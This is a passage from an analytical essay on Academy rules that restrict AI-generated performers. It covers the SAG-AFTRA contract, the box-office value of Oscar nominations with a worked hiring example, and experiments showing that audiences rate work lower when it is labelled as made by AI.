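The Oscar rules wouldn't have helped Park's team, because there is no Oscar for concept artists and the human-only conditions don't cover visual design. An award can also continue after many of the jobs in its field are gone. Binns and Thomas described how Avid's digital editing system, launched in 1989, within a few years replaced the cutting and splicing of film and much of the skilled labour involved. Walter Murch later won the editing Oscar for *The English Patient* (1996), which he cut on an Avid.

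Contracts affect many more workers than awards do. The agreement that SAG-AFTRA's members ratified on 4 June restricts synthetic performers in all the productions it covers, whether or not they compete for an Oscar. Sean Astin, the union's president, said in SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) that the agreement "confronts the realities" of AI and digital identity, among other problems. Thierry Frémaux, the artistic director of Cannes, thought that protecting film workers from AI "requires legislation".

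### What an Oscar is worth to a studio

An awards rule could still save some jobs if studios wanted nominations badly enough. In *What's an Oscar Worth?* (2001), the economist Randy Nelson and colleagues used weekly American box-office data to estimate how nominations and wins affected a film's share of cinemas, revenue per screen and how long it ran. They found substantial financial benefits from nominations and awards for best picture and leading actors, but not for supporting actors.

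Their data come from before streaming, so the amounts are a poor guide to 2026. The difference between leading and supporting roles is more useful. A studio is more likely to try a synthetic performer in a supporting role than in a leading one, and losing a supporting nomination would cost it less.

The rule affects a studio's choice between a human and a generated lead only if voters might otherwise have nominated the generated one. Suppose a generated lead would save $2 million, a nomination is worth $10 million, and a human lead in a serious drama has a 30% chance of getting one. That chance is worth $3 million on average, which is more than the saving. If voters would never nominate a generated lead, the studio would have this reason to hire a human even without the rule. This example leaves aside the union contract and any effect on ticket sales.

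| Film | Synthetic lead's chance of a nomination without the rule | Better choice financially without the rule | Better choice financially with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama, with voters open to AI | 20%, worth $2 million | Synthetic: $4 million against $3 million | Human: $3 million against $2 million |
| Drama, with voters hostile to AI | None | Human: $3 million against $2 million | Human: $3 million against $2 million |
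| Action film in which a human lead has a 1% chance | None | Synthetic: $2 million against $100,000 | Synthetic: $2 million against $100,000 |

Only the first film changes its casting because of the rule. If voters would never have nominated a synthetic performer, as the critics say, the rule saves no jobs in this calculation either. The rule's financial effect should grow as voters become more accepting of AI.

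The rules might also discourage investors in companies like Particle6 by denying AI actors prestige. One person quoted by Creative Bloq argued that nobody can advertise an AI actor's effectiveness if it "can't compete for awards against real people". But lower costs are a strong incentive to use AI. Kent Sanderson, chief executive of the distributor Bleecker Street, said at Cannes that AI would lower production costs. Most films have no realistic chance of an Oscar to weigh against those savings. The rules could plausibly keep a human star in a few prestigious dramas, but they are very unlikely to change who designs the costumes for a superhero film or fills the back of a crowd scene.

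### Whether audiences care who made the work

A Los Angeles Times column contrasted Norwood with Daniel Day-Lewis and argued that software can be made to cry "but never to feel". Feeling is a weak basis for the distinction. Denis Diderot argued in the eighteenth century that great actors stay emotionally detached while they move an audience, and Oscar voters do not check what a nominee felt during a performance.

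Achievement is a better basis for the rules. In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), the philosopher Denis Dutton imagined a listener who admires a pianist's speed on a recording, then learns that an engineer had sped it up. The sound hasn't changed, but the listener was admiring something the pianist didn't do. People who objected to the corrected Hungarian in *The Brutalist* had a similar complaint, although the software changed far less in that case.

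Experiments suggest that many people value a work's human origin separately from what they see or read. In *Humans versus AI*, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated pictures and randomly labelled some as made by humans. People rated the pictures with the human label more highly, especially for profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, the quality of the pictures can't explain the difference.

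*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (C. Blaine Horton Jr. and colleagues, 2023) found the same preference in six experiments with nearly 3,000 people. People rated art lower when it had an AI label, even when they couldn't tell it from human work and even when they believed a person had collaborated with the AI.

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people who weren't poetry experts to judge poems by well-known poets and by a chatbot. The participants tended to prefer the chatbot's poems, but they gave lower ratings when told that AI had written a poem, whether or not that was true.

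These studies support the Academy's claim that human authorship is part of what people admire. They don't show that people are right to admire it or that the preference will last. None tested a two-hour film with a cast and a story. They also suggest that the neutrality in Rule Two may not hold in practice. If people rate a picture lower merely because a person made it with AI, producers know that some Oscar voters will probably do the same to a film.
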